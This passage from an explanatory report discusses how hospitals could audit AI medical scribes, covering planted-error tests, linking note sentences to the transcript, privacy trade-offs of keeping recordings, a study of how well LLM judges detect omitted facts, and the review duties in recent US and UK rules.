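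The correction also works only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. This is hard to achieve with omissions, because notes often repeat facts. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Planted errors also need to be graded for severity, so that a doctor who ignores a harmless detail is not counted as missing a dangerous one. Two language models that graded the same details without written criteria agreed barely more often than chance, but agreement improved a good deal with written criteria.

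A reviewer could accidentally save an error planted in a real patient's draft, just as the staff member in London accidentally saved a false diabetes diagnosis after noticing it. The software would have to track each planted error and remove it before the note entered the record. Invented patients would be safer, but reviewers may recognize the test and read more carefully than usual.

### Links to the source, and patients as readers

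An AI scribe could link each sentence in its draft to the part of the conversation it came from. The doctor could then check a surprising statement in seconds, without relying on memory. If later readers could follow the links too, a mistake such as "PE" might not stay in the record for nearly a decade, because somebody could trace it to its origin. The clinic would have to keep the transcript, at least until the doctor signs.

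Links would also expose sentences that have no source. The software would mark "abdomen soft" as unsupported even if the doctor had examined Mrs. Keller silently, so the doctor would have to say whether the exam took place. Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing sentence has no link. The software could mark the parts of the conversation that the note never uses, but much of that would be small talk.

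There is little evidence on how much any of this helps. The closest test, in which software highlighted likely omissions for clinicians, showed a gain that could have been due to chance. The links help only if doctors click on them, and a link beside every sentence might lead a doctor to assume the note has already been checked.

Patients can check a record without a recording of the visit, because they remember it. Patients exposed both the copied "PE" and the false diabetes diagnosis. But patients with less education report fewer mistakes, so a clinic that relied on complaints would learn least about the people most likely to miss an error. The clinic might learn more by asking about specific items, such as allergies, drugs and next steps, than by asking "is anything wrong?", which leaves patients to notice what is missing. Somebody also has to be responsible for making corrections, since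 some patients have spent months trying to get one.

### The trouble with keeping recordings

Several of these methods need a recording, and patients may not want to be recorded. People tell doctors about drug use, abuse and affairs, and a leaked recording would reveal more than a leaked note. A recording can also pick up a relative or an interpreter.

In California, everyone in the room must explicitly consent before each recording, according to the California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026). In England, the health service accepts implied consent to the use of a scribe, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). Patients who consent to a scribe have not necessarily consented to an auditor listening to the recording weeks later, so a clinic should explain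 both uses. Patients who refuse will be missing from the audit, and their notes may contain different errors.

Some vendors don't store audio, according to UTHealth Houston's guide to AI scribes, *Introducing*. This protects privacy but removes evidence an auditor needs. Hospitals that keep material have to decide which transcripts, prompts and confidence scores belong to the legal medical record, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*. Hospitals may also worry that a patient's lawyer could use a recording to show that a note was wrong.

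A hospital could limit the risk by keeping all recordings for a short time, say two weeks, and drawing its sample after the doctors have signed. It would then delete the recordings it had not selected, and delete the rest after the audit. Deciding before the visit which recordings to keep would expose fewer patients, but the audit would be reliable only if the doctors could not find out which visits were in the sample. Either way, if a fault came to light a year later, there would be no recordings left to check.

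### Language models that check the notes

A second language model can compare a note with the transcript for a few cents, so vendors and hospitals are turning to such "AI judges". In an August 2026 study, Fox and colleagues tested whether these judges work. They listed the facts that each transcript established and revised the note until it contained them. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed or one statement added or altered. The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and 112 complete notes.

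When shown a flawed note and a correct version of the same note, most judges usually scored the flawed one lower if it contained something false. If it left something out, they did little better than chance. Judges that read one note at a time, as they would in a hospital, did no better. One design flagged 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of the complete ones. New wording, repeated votes and automatic rewriting of the instructions changed how often judges flagged notes but did not make the flags much more reliable.

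The researchers' explanation is that the model can compare a false sentence with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves nothing in the note to compare. They therefore had the model first list the important facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. One version did this in a single model call, and another in a series of separate steps.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
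|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Open question with worked examples | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| List of facts, single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
| List of facts, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

The list by itself explains only about a third of the improvement. Most of the improvement came from making the model decide separately for each fact whether the note contained it. How the software combines those decisions also matters, because with about 38 facts per note, one missing fact barely changes the average. On a subset of the notes, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6 percent of those with an omission, while a rule that flagged any missing critical fact caught 20.6 percent with no more false alarms. A hospital that tracks an average completeness score could therefore overlook a missing allergy.

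Even the better versions miss most notes with an omission. They do worst when a fact is missing from its proper place but still appears under another heading. The single call caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the separate steps caught none. A reader who checks only the usual heading will miss the fact, though it may still be found by reading the whole note. The version with separate steps was also worse than ordinary judges at spotting false additions, so a hospital using it would need another judge for those.

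The results also changed when the judges read 261 notes from real scribes. The single call flagged 85 percent of the notes with a known omission, but also 44 percent of those in which an earlier check had found no errors. Some of that 44 percent may have contained real omissions that the earlier check missed. With an adjusted threshold, the single call flagged 32 percent of the notes with a known omission and 5 percent of the others. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes that people have already checked.

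With those adjusted rates, a model judge would need to read about 930 notes for a 95 percent chance of flagging one with an omission that occurs in 1 percent of notes. This would cost less than $150, even if the model read every note three times. It would also raise about 48 false alarms. Checking them at 11.4 minutes each would take a person about nine hours, compared with 114 hours for the human audit, but this saving applies only to omissions the model can detect.

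Fox's team works for a company that sells AI evaluation, and a physician who checked some of the results is also an author. The physician reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which result, and agreed with the separate steps every time. A more basic limit is that a judge will pass a misheard drug name if the transcript contains the same mistake.

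### What the rules require

In June 2026, Rhode Island became the first American state with a law specifically about AI scribes, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. Providers must tell patients that they use AI to document visits and must "review the AI-generated documentation for accuracy after the visit" (quoted in Data Protection Report, *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law*, 2026). The bill introduced in February required only the notice (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act*, 2026). The final law adds a duty to review but does not say how thorough the review must be or require anyone to check whether the review works.

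Since September 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review all records created with it, in line with the state medical board's standards. An AI scribe that only writes up the conversation may fall outside that wording. The Texas Legislature's text of the original bill was stricter, covering "diagnostic or other purposes" and requiring practitioners to ensure that the information was accurate before entering it in the record. The final law allows fines of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation, but a signature would be the easiest way to prove that a review took place. UTHealth Houston's guide gives a typical sentence for doctors to sign, stating that they have "reviewed and verified" the documentation.

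Britain's regulator, the MHRA, describes low-risk products partly by whether a human reviews their output. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) explained that a scribe intended only to summarize a conversation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, while a product that saves its notes without review and orders tests itself is a medical device. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on doctors and hospitals, and calls for systems to detect harm. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports other critics' concern that doctors will have to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The MHRA's examples of exempt products all assume that a clinician will review the output, but they set no standard for how many errors that review should catch.

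NHS England asks hospitals to supervise AI scribes with more than a signature. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to have users approve every output, audit clinical documentation continually, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Its 2026 letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, asks boards to consider automation bias and to secure contract rights to check performance, including when the vendor updates its model. A hospital that followed both documents would learn a good deal about its scribe, but not necessarily what share of errors its doctors catch, because neither asks for that figure. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* promises further guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027.

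The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued similar advice. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), their advice is to test tools on local data and audit them regularly for bias. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that this advice is not binding.

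Since October 2026, insurers in Alabama that use AI to decide whether to approve care in advance have been required by law to certify every year that someone periodically monitors its accuracy, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Indiana now forbids insurers to lower a billing code on the basis of AI alone, without a health professional's review of the patient's record. Neither law requires insurers to test how many errors a human reviewer catches.
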